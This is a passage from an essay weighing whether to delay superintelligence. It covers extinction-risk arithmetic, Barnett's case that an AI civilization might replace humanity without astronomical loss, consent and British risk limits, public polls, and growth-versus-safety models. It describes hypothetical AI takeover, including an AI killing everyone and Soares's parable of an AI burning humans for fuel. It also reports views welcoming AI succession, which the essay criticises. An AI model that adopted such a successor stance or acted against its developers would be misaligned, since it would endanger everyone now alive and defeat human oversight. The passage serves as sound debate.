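The second row uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The third uses the rate that the *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, adopted to discount the future. The last uses the rate Thorstad chose to represent pessimism about existential risk. Anyone who accepts that rate and expects it to last can't also claim that a small cut in the risk from AI is worth millions of years.

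Even if later centuries will be better, a high risk per century makes reducing this century's risk much less valuable. *High risk, low reward* considers a case in which the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, so the tenth century is worth 100 times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth almost 50,000 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20 percent.

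The best defense of prevention is to argue that humanity is living through a short dangerous period. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterward, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 16 centuries to humanity's expected survival. If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, the same cut adds less than half a century. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. They should put survival first if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

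Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Colonies on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid, but probably not from a superintelligence that had already conquered the Earth. More international cooperation would help, but India and China each already have more than 15 percent of the world's population. Even a world government would therefore have fewer than seven times as many citizens to protect as either country, and Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that.

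However, he deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, relies heavily on that possibility. Nuclear weapons are a state risk, because the danger builds up with every year people live alongside them. Superintelligence may be mostly a transition risk, where the danger comes from the change itself. If humanity survives the transition, the danger may not return, and a well-behaved superintelligence might remove other dangers too.

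*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's survival in the long run. At 5 percent, with a billion years to come, the expected future is 50 million years, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 500,000 years. At the *Stern Review*'s constant rate of extinction risk, the same increase is worth ten years. The post's author told a commenter that choosing 5 percent instead of 0.5 or 50 was a subjective judgment. But even at 0.5 percent, one point would be worth 50,000 years, so Thorstad's objection succeeds only if lasting safety is extremely unlikely.

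This reply also limits how long people should wait. If superintelligence would make humanity safe from other dangers, every year of delay leaves people exposed to them. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a one-year wait must cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a much larger reduction than one in a billion, but a safety program making real progress could still achieve it.

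### Tiny chances of vast gains

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends the case for prevention and gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could hold. With a number that large, an action with a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of preventing extinction would save a trillion lives in expectation, making it better than an action certain to save everyone alive today. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of enormous gains override everything else.

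The usual reply is that the case for work on AI doesn't depend on such tiny chances. Even the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is far larger than 1 in 10⁴⁰, and a government that could require safety testing might change the risk by a meaningful amount. If an action changed the risk by only 1 in 10⁴⁰, nobody could tell whether the action raised or lowered it.

That reply addresses the tiny probabilities but not the size of the sacrifice. By the 11-million-year calculation, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a century's delay if there are no other dangers. Nearly everyone alive today would die during that century, many from diseases that a successful superintelligence might have cured. Thorstad notes that adding up value across the far future can require people to neglect present problems such as poverty, and that some readers will consider this plainly wrong.

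Someone can avoid that result by limiting how much one generation has to give up for later ones. Such a limit would rule out waiting a century to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, but it would leave plenty of room for a delay of a few years. Bostrom acknowledged that views which mix utilitarian and other considerations might not lead to his conclusion. The case for prevention also doesn't depend entirely on future generations, since Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the lives of people alive today already justify spending much more on it.

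### If an AI civilization remained

An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterward, along with whatever it built, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that this difference undermines the usual case for delaying AI for the sake of the future.

Utilitarians count wellbeing equally whoever has it, and most think species is irrelevant. AIs that took over could settle the galaxy and create enormous numbers of minds with lives worth living. The future Bostrom wanted to protect would then still happen, but with different inhabitants. Barnett thinks people who would still sacrifice almost anything to prevent an AI takeover are relying on a preference for their own species. He compares them to a nationalist who cares more about the survival of the nation than about the people in it.

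Barnett says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy because eight billion people would die, but that it wouldn't be bad on an astronomical scale. On this view, the deaths from a takeover must be weighed against the deaths from a delay. In his example, a ten-year pause lowers AI risk from 2 to 1 percent, and about 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, die during the pause. If AI could have saved them, the pause would cause far more deaths in expectation than it would prevent.

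That example assumes that AI would prevent every death from the first day, which no medical technology could do, and that research would remove only a tenth of a percentage point of risk per year. If the risk started at 20 percent, halving it would save more people than would die because of the pause, even if AI could have prevented every death during it.

Barnett also compares an AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and people with somewhat different values will inherit the world. He finds it unclear that inheritance by AIs would be much worse. But parents usually choose to have children and pass on to them much of what they care about, whereas a hostile takeover would kill both the parents and the children.

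To test how much people care about the human species, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everybody alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, after which a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to prefer the first, and he is probably right. That preference would show that people wouldn't sacrifice everything for humanity's survival, but they might still sacrifice something for it.

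Some influential people go further than Barnett and would welcome such a succession. Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. *The New York Times* reported that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares quote both men in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor." *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that these ideas are gaining momentum but notes that some supporters explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction.

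### What AI successors would have to be like

The first reply to Barnett is that the AIs might not be conscious. A civilization of machines that felt nothing would contain no wellbeing, even if it spread to every star. Barnett answers that many people who worry about AI risk also think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. On that theory, advanced AIs could well be conscious, though nobody has a test that would settle the question.

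Even conscious AIs might not create much that is worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, including ones very unlike human minds. They oppose rushing because they expect it to fill the universe with things nobody enjoys. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns every human for fuel, destroys alien civilizations and covers galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex, but they have no audience, and the AI itself has never felt anything.

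Barnett could respond that developers train AIs on human writing, so real AIs are likely to share more human values than a mind picked at random. He thinks an AI civilization could turn out much better or much worse than a human one, and that people should suspend judgment until they have evidence. But in the case at issue, an AI has just killed eight billion people, and that alone is evidence that it cares little about the wellbeing of others. A peaceful transfer of power to AIs would give more reason for hope.

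It also matters how close the two civilizations would have to be in value. The table uses the billion-year example again, without other dangers. Waiting still cuts the risk of an AI killing everyone from 10 to 9 percent, but now the AIs' civilization has some value of its own.

| Expected value of the AI civilization, compared with a human one | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 million years |
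| Half as valuable | 5.2 million years |
| 99 percent as valuable | 100,000 years |
| Equally valuable | None |

Uncertainty about whether AIs would have lives worth living does little to weaken Bostrom's argument. Someone who thinks an AI civilization has a 50 percent chance of being as good as a human one, and would otherwise be worthless, should still accept a delay of millions of years. Barnett's objection works only if the expected value of an AI civilization is almost exactly equal to that of a human one, or higher. If it is higher, a consistent utilitarian should hope for an AI takeover. That is Sutton's side of the debate, and Barnett does not go nearly that far.

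Barnett is right that people who want a delay rarely argue for the difference in value between a human future and an AI one, and that they should. But if AI successors could have immensely valuable lives, it also matters enormously which AIs people build. Waiting until researchers understood how to create conscious, happy and peaceful minds would shorten those minds' future only slightly, just as it would for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they reject the choice between permanent human supremacy and handing the future to the first superintelligence anyone manages to build.

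They also hold that wiping out humanity would be a terrible wrong whatever came afterward. Someone who murders a family and gives the house to a happier family has still committed murder. Barnett agrees that the deaths would be a disaster, so this reply doesn't restore the astronomical stakes. But it does show that his comparison of deaths is incomplete, because many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them from disease.

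### Dying out and being gone

The philosopher Émile Torres separates two questions that get confused in this debate: how bad the process of dying out would be, and how bad it would be for humanity to be gone. A person can dread a painful death without dreading nonexistence, and Torres thinks attitudes to extinction divide the same way.

Equivalence views, as Torres calls them, hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved. On these views, if a superintelligence persuaded everyone by honest argument to have no children, and humanity died out peacefully over 120 years, nothing bad would have happened. If the AI instead killed everyone with drones or engineered diseases, that would be the worst catastrophe in history, but only because it killed the most people. Parfit compares killing 99 percent of humanity with killing 100 percent, and equivalence views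 imply that the additional deaths would be about as bad as any other 82 million deaths.

Further-loss views, such as Parfit's and Bostrom's, also count humanity's absence as bad, whether because of lost happiness, unfinished science or the end of everything people have tried to pass on. On these views, even a peaceful extinction would be a tragedy. The 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime.

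Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity were gone, because of the suffering in human life or the damage people do to nature. Most of them still reject killing anyone to bring this about. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks the only acceptable route is for people to stop having children.

Torres largely accepts an equivalence view but still wants strong efforts to prevent extinction. One reason is that dying out could involve a kind of suffering that other disasters don't. People in a war or an epidemic can hope that their children will survive or that someone will rebuild, but people who knew they were the last would not have that comfort.

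Torres also points out that many philosophers define "humanity" broadly enough to include AI. Bostrom has used it to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading advocates of prioritizing the far future, include nonbiological descendants whose lives matter at least as much as ours. Under either definition, a superintelligence could kill every living person without causing "human extinction." Two people could therefore sign the same statement against extinction even though one would accept machines replacing humans.

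Barnett's position combines parts of two of Torres's categories. He agrees with the equivalence theorists that a takeover would be terrible because of the killing, and with Bostrom that an empty universe would be a further loss, but he doubts that AI would leave it empty. Almost everyone in the debate, including most pro-extinctionists, condemns an AI that kills people against their will, but they disagree about how much present people should give up to make that less likely.

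## Who may accept such a risk on everyone's behalf?

Jones and Bostrom both leave the decision to a planner who wants what is best for people in general. In reality, a handful of companies decide how fast to build AI, and nearly everyone who would die if it went wrong has no say in their plans. Even if a gamble would benefit the average person, it may be wrong to take it without asking the people it puts at risk.

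### Why a good bet can be wrong to impose

Suppose a financial adviser stakes a client's $10,000 on a bet that has a 60 percent chance of tripling the money and otherwise loses it all. On average, the client ends up with $18,000. If the adviser never asked, the client has a legitimate complaint even when the bet pays off. Expected value can show that a bet is worth taking, but that doesn't give anyone the right to make it with someone else's money without permission.

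Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström argues that Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5, had an even stronger duty to hold back, because nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, far more lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he would be putting at risk.

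The example is a little too easy because the jump is a terrible deal for the passengers, whereas Bostrom thinks superintelligence could be a good deal for people who will otherwise die of old age. In a closer parallel, the passengers have all eaten poisonous mushrooms, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would improve everyone's chances of survival by more than the jump would reduce them. The driver should still ask the passengers first, because they may know something the driver doesn't and the driver would be risking their lives.

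People can't have a right against every risk, though, since any driver slightly endangers every pedestrian. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a risk must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights, and found no obvious place to draw the line. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

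Driving roughly passes this test, because most people at risk from traffic also depend on cars, ambulances and delivery trucks. AI passes less easily, because extinction would kill shareholders and farm laborers alike, but the shareholders stand to gain far more if things go well. A cure for aging that reached everyone would be a strong answer to this complaint, since it could leave almost everyone better off in expectation, but nobody has yet guaranteed farm laborers a share of the benefits.

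Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery raises the same problem, because choosing surgery for yourself is very different from having a surgeon choose it for you. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would almost certainly save their life, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs them even if they recover. Doctors do treat unconscious patients without consent when waiting would kill them, but that exception doesn't apply to AI, because people can say whether they accept the risk.

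### From individual consent to a majority

The medical rule can't simply carry over to AI, because a person who objects to superintelligence can't avoid the risk by refusing, as a patient can with surgery. Häggström, drawing on Hansson's work, explains that if every person had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, and the technological progress that made societies rich would stop. If people have no veto, they can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then misleading to speak of informed consent at all.

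Häggström therefore concludes that the medical concept "does not seem well-suited" to engineering projects that affect whole societies. He asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He would want this even if extinction were impossible, because AI is likely to upend jobs and much else in society.

In his 2026 criticism of Bostrom, Häggström made the demand more specific by saying that companies should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He thought requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, "which even I might say is a bit much."

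Majority consent protects each person less than a patient's own consent does. If 60 percent of the world agreed, about 3.3 billion people would still face a risk they hadn't accepted. A majority could also agree to something reckless, so the risk itself would still need a limit even with majority consent.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person name their "Faust parameter," the highest extinction risk they would accept from continued AI development. His own is 2 percent, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't name a figure, but he puts the current risk well into double digits and thinks developers should have to prove it is small. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

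### How regulators limit other dangers

People have taken a risk of this kind before. Ahead of the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their report, dated 1946, called this very unlikely but said further work was "highly desirable." The test went ahead without the public's knowledge.

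That was a secret wartime project. In peacetime, governments commonly limit the risks that companies may impose on the public. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out its approach in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The approach starts from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Above an upper limit, HSE treats a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Cost-benefit analysis matters mainly below that limit, because on its own it would permit any risk if the benefit were large enough.

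When an activity that benefits society endangers members of the public, Britain's Health and Safety Executive puts the upper limit for each person at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. It regards risks below about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must make it as low as is reasonably practicable.

A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years works out as follows:

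yearly risk = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 1.05%

1.05% / 0.01% = 105

The risk is therefore about 105 times the limit. HSE puts the average person's annual chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100, so AI would roughly double that chance.

The table applies the same method to other estimates, spreading each risk evenly over its period.

| Estimate of extinction risk | Risk per year | Compared with HSE's limit |
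|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner: one in three within ten years | 4.0% | 400 times |
| Jacob Coxon: 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 105 times |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament: 3.9% by 2100 | 0.05% | 5 times |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | Half |

The superforecasters' estimate puts the risk from AI below the upper limit, but still at about 50 times the broadly acceptable level. Spreading the risk evenly over time also makes AI look safer, because much of the danger would probably come in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence. If all of the 0.38 percent risk fell within one decade, the annual risk in that decade would be nearly four times the upper limit.

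These limits concern one person's chance of dying, and HSE is stricter when many people could die together. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone would be about once in 820 billion years. Nobody could show that any AI met that standard, and natural dangers such as asteroids far exceed it, so the rule can't sensibly be extended to human extinction.

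HSE calls its figures guidelines, and it designed its multiple-death figure for industrial sites. It says the limits rarely matter in practice because most industries are much safer than the limits require. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

Supporters of AI can cite HSE's point in the same document that electricity kills a few people every year but saves many more by running lights, heating and life-support machines. An AI that cured diseases might do the same on a much larger scale. But HSE is discussing risks of around one in a million. For intolerable risks, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, requires action "almost irrespective of cost."

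A society can accept a risk without unanimity, as Britain did with the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. The figure of once in 5,000 years comes from a study of those plants. Parliament discussed the danger to local people, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The residents did not each give their consent, but they could vote for the people who decided. Most of the world's population has no such influence over American AI companies.

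### What people say they want

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in." The second condition is a demand for consent, but the statement doesn't specify which public must agree or how to measure its agreement.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the statement, also surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, after giving them short definitions of the main terms. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64 percent wanted developers either to hold off on superhuman AI until there is proof that people can control it safely, or never to build it at all. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly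 as possible. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That overstates the result, because his 95 percent includes the roughly 30 percent who chose none of these positions.

Pollsters that don't campaign for a ban have also found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll published on October 8 put the figures at 64 and 8 percent (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The alarm after Coxon's resignation in September can't explain this majority, which already existed in February.

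Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) offered American adults four options for what AI companies should do. More chose slowing down (47 percent) than stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30 percent). Seventy-three percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

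Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The survey asked them to choose between pairs of policies, one of which was a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
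|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Voters prefer a ban by 63 to 17 percent in one result and reject one by 66 to 21 in another, so a campaigner and an AI company could each truthfully claim public support. Yet 82 percent of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody presents the other side, so the 82 percent is probably somewhat inflated. Voters could also sincerely give both answers, because a ban on everything more powerful than today's AI goes much further than a ban on superintelligence.

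Answers also change when the question mentions a drawback of caution. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 favored moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. A Public First poll for Politico, taken online from September 13 to 15, 2026, asked more directly whether Americans would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), only 43 percent would, while 37 percent preferred to take the risk and keep the lead.

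Most Americans also do not reject AI outright. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5 percent disagreed with the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

The polls are good evidence that Americans want more caution and binding safety rules, but weak evidence about how long a delay they would tolerate. The pollsters didn't ask what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a cure for cancer or a much longer life. Americans are also only about 4 percent of humanity, so even a unanimous American poll couldn't show whether the world consents.

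### Whose consent a delay would need

Nobody asks the people who would die during a delay whether they agree to wait for an AI that might have saved them. A supporter of faster AI progress can object that if consent matters, it should matter for the person with terminal cancer as well as for the healthy person who fears extinction.

One answer is that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. A company that decides not to build superintelligence leaves a cancer patient no worse off than before. This argument is weaker as a defense of a ban, which would stop willing developers from helping willing patients. Governments sometimes forbid treatments that patients want, but they owe those patients a good reason. Here the reason would be that the treatment can't be given to one patient without endangering everyone else.

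Settling this conflict by vote is fairer than leaving it to the companies, because the dying and the healthy would both have a say. If voters chose to wait, they could also reverse that decision at the next vote, though too late for anyone who had died by then.

The companies might reply that elected governments allow them to proceed, and that President Trump, who won an election, opposes slowing down. But voters choose a president for many reasons, and 67 percent of American adults disapprove of how he handles AI, as Ortutay and Sanders also reported. The reply fails entirely for people in other countries, who had no vote in that election.

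## Could faster progress make humanity safer?

People who vote to wait for safer AI would still face other dangers while they waited, such as nuclear weapons and deadly engineered viruses. Some economists argue that stopping technological progress is therefore dangerous, and that speeding it up could make humanity more likely to survive. The argument is fairly strong for technology in general but weaker for AI.

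Blocking one technology also doesn't stop people from wanting what it provides. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying reactors meant burning more coal.

### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

Gan compares state risk to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and transition risk to the danger of each stretch of the ascent. Climbing faster reduces the number of days on the mountain but not the number of stretches.

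Suppose humanity has to pass through three dangerous levels of technology to reach a fourth that is safe. The numbers here are invented.

| Level | State risk per year | Transition risk of moving to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2% |

If each level lasts 20 years, the risks add up as follows:

state risk: 20 × (0.1% + 0.4% + 0.2%) = 14%

transition risk: 1% + 3% + 2% = 6%

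chance of catastrophe: 1 − exp(−0.20) = 18.1%

The last line converts the total of 20 percent into a probability, which is slightly lower because a catastrophe can happen only once. If each level lasts 10 years instead, state risk halves and transition risk stays the same. But haste may make each step more dangerous, for example if laboratories skip tests to save time.

| Pace | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
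|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years per level | 14% | 6% | 18.1% |
| 10 years per level | 7% | 6% | 12.2% |
| 10 years, each step twice as dangerous | 7% | 12% | 17.3% |
| 10 years, each step three times as dangerous | 7% | 18% | 22.1% |

With these numbers, doubling the speed is safer unless it makes each step more than about 2.2 times as dangerous.

Humanity could also stop at level 1 forever. The risk there is 0.1 percent a year, so it would take 200 years to accumulate as much risk as the slow path. Stopping is therefore safest for everyone alive today, but worst for humanity in the long run, because the risk continues every year.

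### The case for speed

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, have developed this argument over several versions of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Aschenbrenner summed up an early version in *The Risks of Stagnation* by writing that "it is growth that leads to safety."

In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe two ways growth can lower risk once a dangerous technology exists. Growth brings technical remedies sooner, like the vaccines that made people less vulnerable to plagues. It also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

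The effect of wealth can produce what they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from a similar curve for pollution, which tends to rise as a country industrializes and fall once its people can afford to care about clean air. In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly risk of catastrophe as

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety, and x is the share of that amount they consume. They give up the rest by paying for protection or doing without dangerous products. The exponents α and β set how strongly technology raises the risk and how strongly sacrifice lowers it.

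While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so a planner keeps x at 1 and the risk rises with technology. Later the planner cuts x and the risk falls. Long-run survival is possible only if β is larger than α, which means people could lower the risk by spending all further growth on safety. Risk aversion must also be above 1. If it isn't, the planner never gives up enough consumption, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

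Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent today and risk aversion of 1.5. The risk rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving. If technology suddenly leaps ahead by ten years, humanity skips a decade of state risk, and its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for ten years of progress. If the same leap added a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, humanity would be less likely to survive than without the leap.

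David Thorstad called an earlier form of this argument the best case that humanity's dangerous period will end, according to a *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*. But he objected that it tied risk to consumption, when the worst dangers probably come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied that their revised model avoids this problem because it makes risk depend directly on technology.

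### When acceleration backfires

The effect of speed on transition risk depends on how much the yearly danger rises with the pace of development. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly danger, the total risk doesn't change, because the danger lasts half as long. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger, the total risk doubles.

In the latest version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the case in which danger rises more than proportionally with speed. Faster growth then raises transition risk but still lowers state risk, so an intermediate speed can be safest. That speed is always above zero if there is any state risk. They call the safest growth rate "typically positive" and say it may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

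A positive rate can still be very slow, though. Take the worked example again, and suppose that doubling the speed doubles the danger of each step. If s is the speed compared with 20 years per level, then

total risk = 14%/s + 6% × s

This is lowest when s = √(14/6), or about 1.5, which means 13 years at each level. If the state risks were only a tenth as large, the best speed would be √(1.4/6), or about 0.48, which means 41 years at each level. So someone can accept the general result and still want progress to be much slower than it is.

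Acceleration can also be disastrous when safety measures improve on their own schedule. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology makes the world more dangerous, and the policies and tools that make it safer don't arrive any sooner when technology speeds up. A large enough acceleration then lowers the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate, however fast laboratories work, could create the same kind of problem on a smaller scale.

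Good policy makes this less likely, especially when one safety measure covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects people no matter how many risky virus experiments are going on, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model of transition risk overestimates how often one measure can cover every experiment.

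### Why AI may be an exception

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, applies the general argument to AI: if making AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 exposes people to less danger. That is true of state risk. But in a January 2025 presentation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves used "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. If a superintelligence would take over within a week of being switched on, building it sooner doesn't reduce the danger. Extra time might, if researchers used it to make the system safer.

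AI also carries some state risk. As Gan points out, a model in use for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the rapid final stage of AI development, and assumes that half of the total hazard is state risk. The total is log 4, or 1.386, so each half is 0.693.

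Suppose that stage took twice as long and researchers learned nothing more about safety. State risk would double and transition risk would stay the same:

1 − exp(−(1.386 + 0.693)) = 87.5%

To bring the risk back down to 75 percent, safety researchers would have to learn enough in the extra time to cut the hazard by a third. Slower development therefore lowers the risk only if safety research is productive enough. Nobody has measured how productive it is, and the even split between state and transition risk is an assumption.

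A second difficulty is that the general result requires all kinds of progress to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that it doesn't cover cases where only some technologies arrive early. AI could also accelerate medicine, computer security and safety research, as supporters of speed can point out, but legislatures and courts are unlikely to speed up as much as AI companies do.

The wealth effect may also come too late, because people have to get richer, recognize the danger and then agree to pay for protection. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI's values could become locked in before people realize that growth is making extinction more likely, in which case they might never take the necessary measures. Competition makes the planner's careful choices even less realistic, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that companies may race even when they expect racing to leave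 them worse off.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology lowers long-run risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They cite Shulman and Thornley's view that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal. With AI, even a brief policy failure might outweigh those benefits if it were severe.

They also don't oppose regulating AI. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads governments to strictly regulate dangerous technology sooner. The model is therefore a poor defense of Marc Andreessen's position, because he wants faster growth but opposes the kind of regulation that makes growth safe.

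### What a year's advance is worth

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what would happen if a burst of progress put all of civilization, including science, the economy and moral norms, one year ahead of schedule. Whether this would do any good depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose humanity has five years left, and life improves from 10 units of wellbeing in the first year to 14 in the last.

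| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 60 |
| Advance, end date fixed | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 65 |
| Advance, end comes a year sooner | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 50 |

If an asteroid will hit on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's standard of living with one at a higher standard. But if an invention causes extinction, faster progress brings the invention forward too. Every remaining year is better than it would have been, but the total value falls by 10, which is what the skipped first year was worth. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

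Ord objects that people who argue for faster progress hardly ever ask which kind of ending is more likely. He declines to guess himself, and he doesn't conclude that progress is bad. Historical evidence that progress has improved lives can't show whether it is also bringing the end closer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural dangers have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, so humanity's own inventions are probably the greater threat for now. But if people survive that threat, they might last until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Humanity's end date would then be nearly fixed, so speeding up progress by a year would be a gain.

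Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether a catastrophe ever happens, so their model counts no loss when an unavoidable catastrophe comes sooner, while Ord counts the year that people lose. A simple calculation can combine the two approaches. If the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, skipping a year avoids a 0.1 percent chance of losing the whole future but loses a year of life at today's level. When progress also brings the end forward, skipping the year is worthwhile only if humanity's expected future is worth more than 1,000 years like this one.

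### Changing the order of inventions

An alternative to speeding up or slowing down all technology is differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means delaying dangerous inventions and hurrying those that protect people, so that the protection arrives first.

The order in which inventions arrive can change the risk even if the overall pace stays the same. For example, two inventions might each take ten years of work, one after the other. One makes it easy to design viruses and adds a state risk of 0.2 percent a year. The other makes vaccines within days and cuts that risk to 0.05 percent. If the virus tool comes first, people face the full risk for ten years, which adds up to 2 percent. Building the vaccine system first avoids that 2 percent, and both inventions still exist after 20 years.

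Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the principle, and think supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering could well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier model by Charles Jones in which growth competes with safety for the same inventors but isn't itself harmful. In that case, a government could change the order partly by funding different work, without banning anything.

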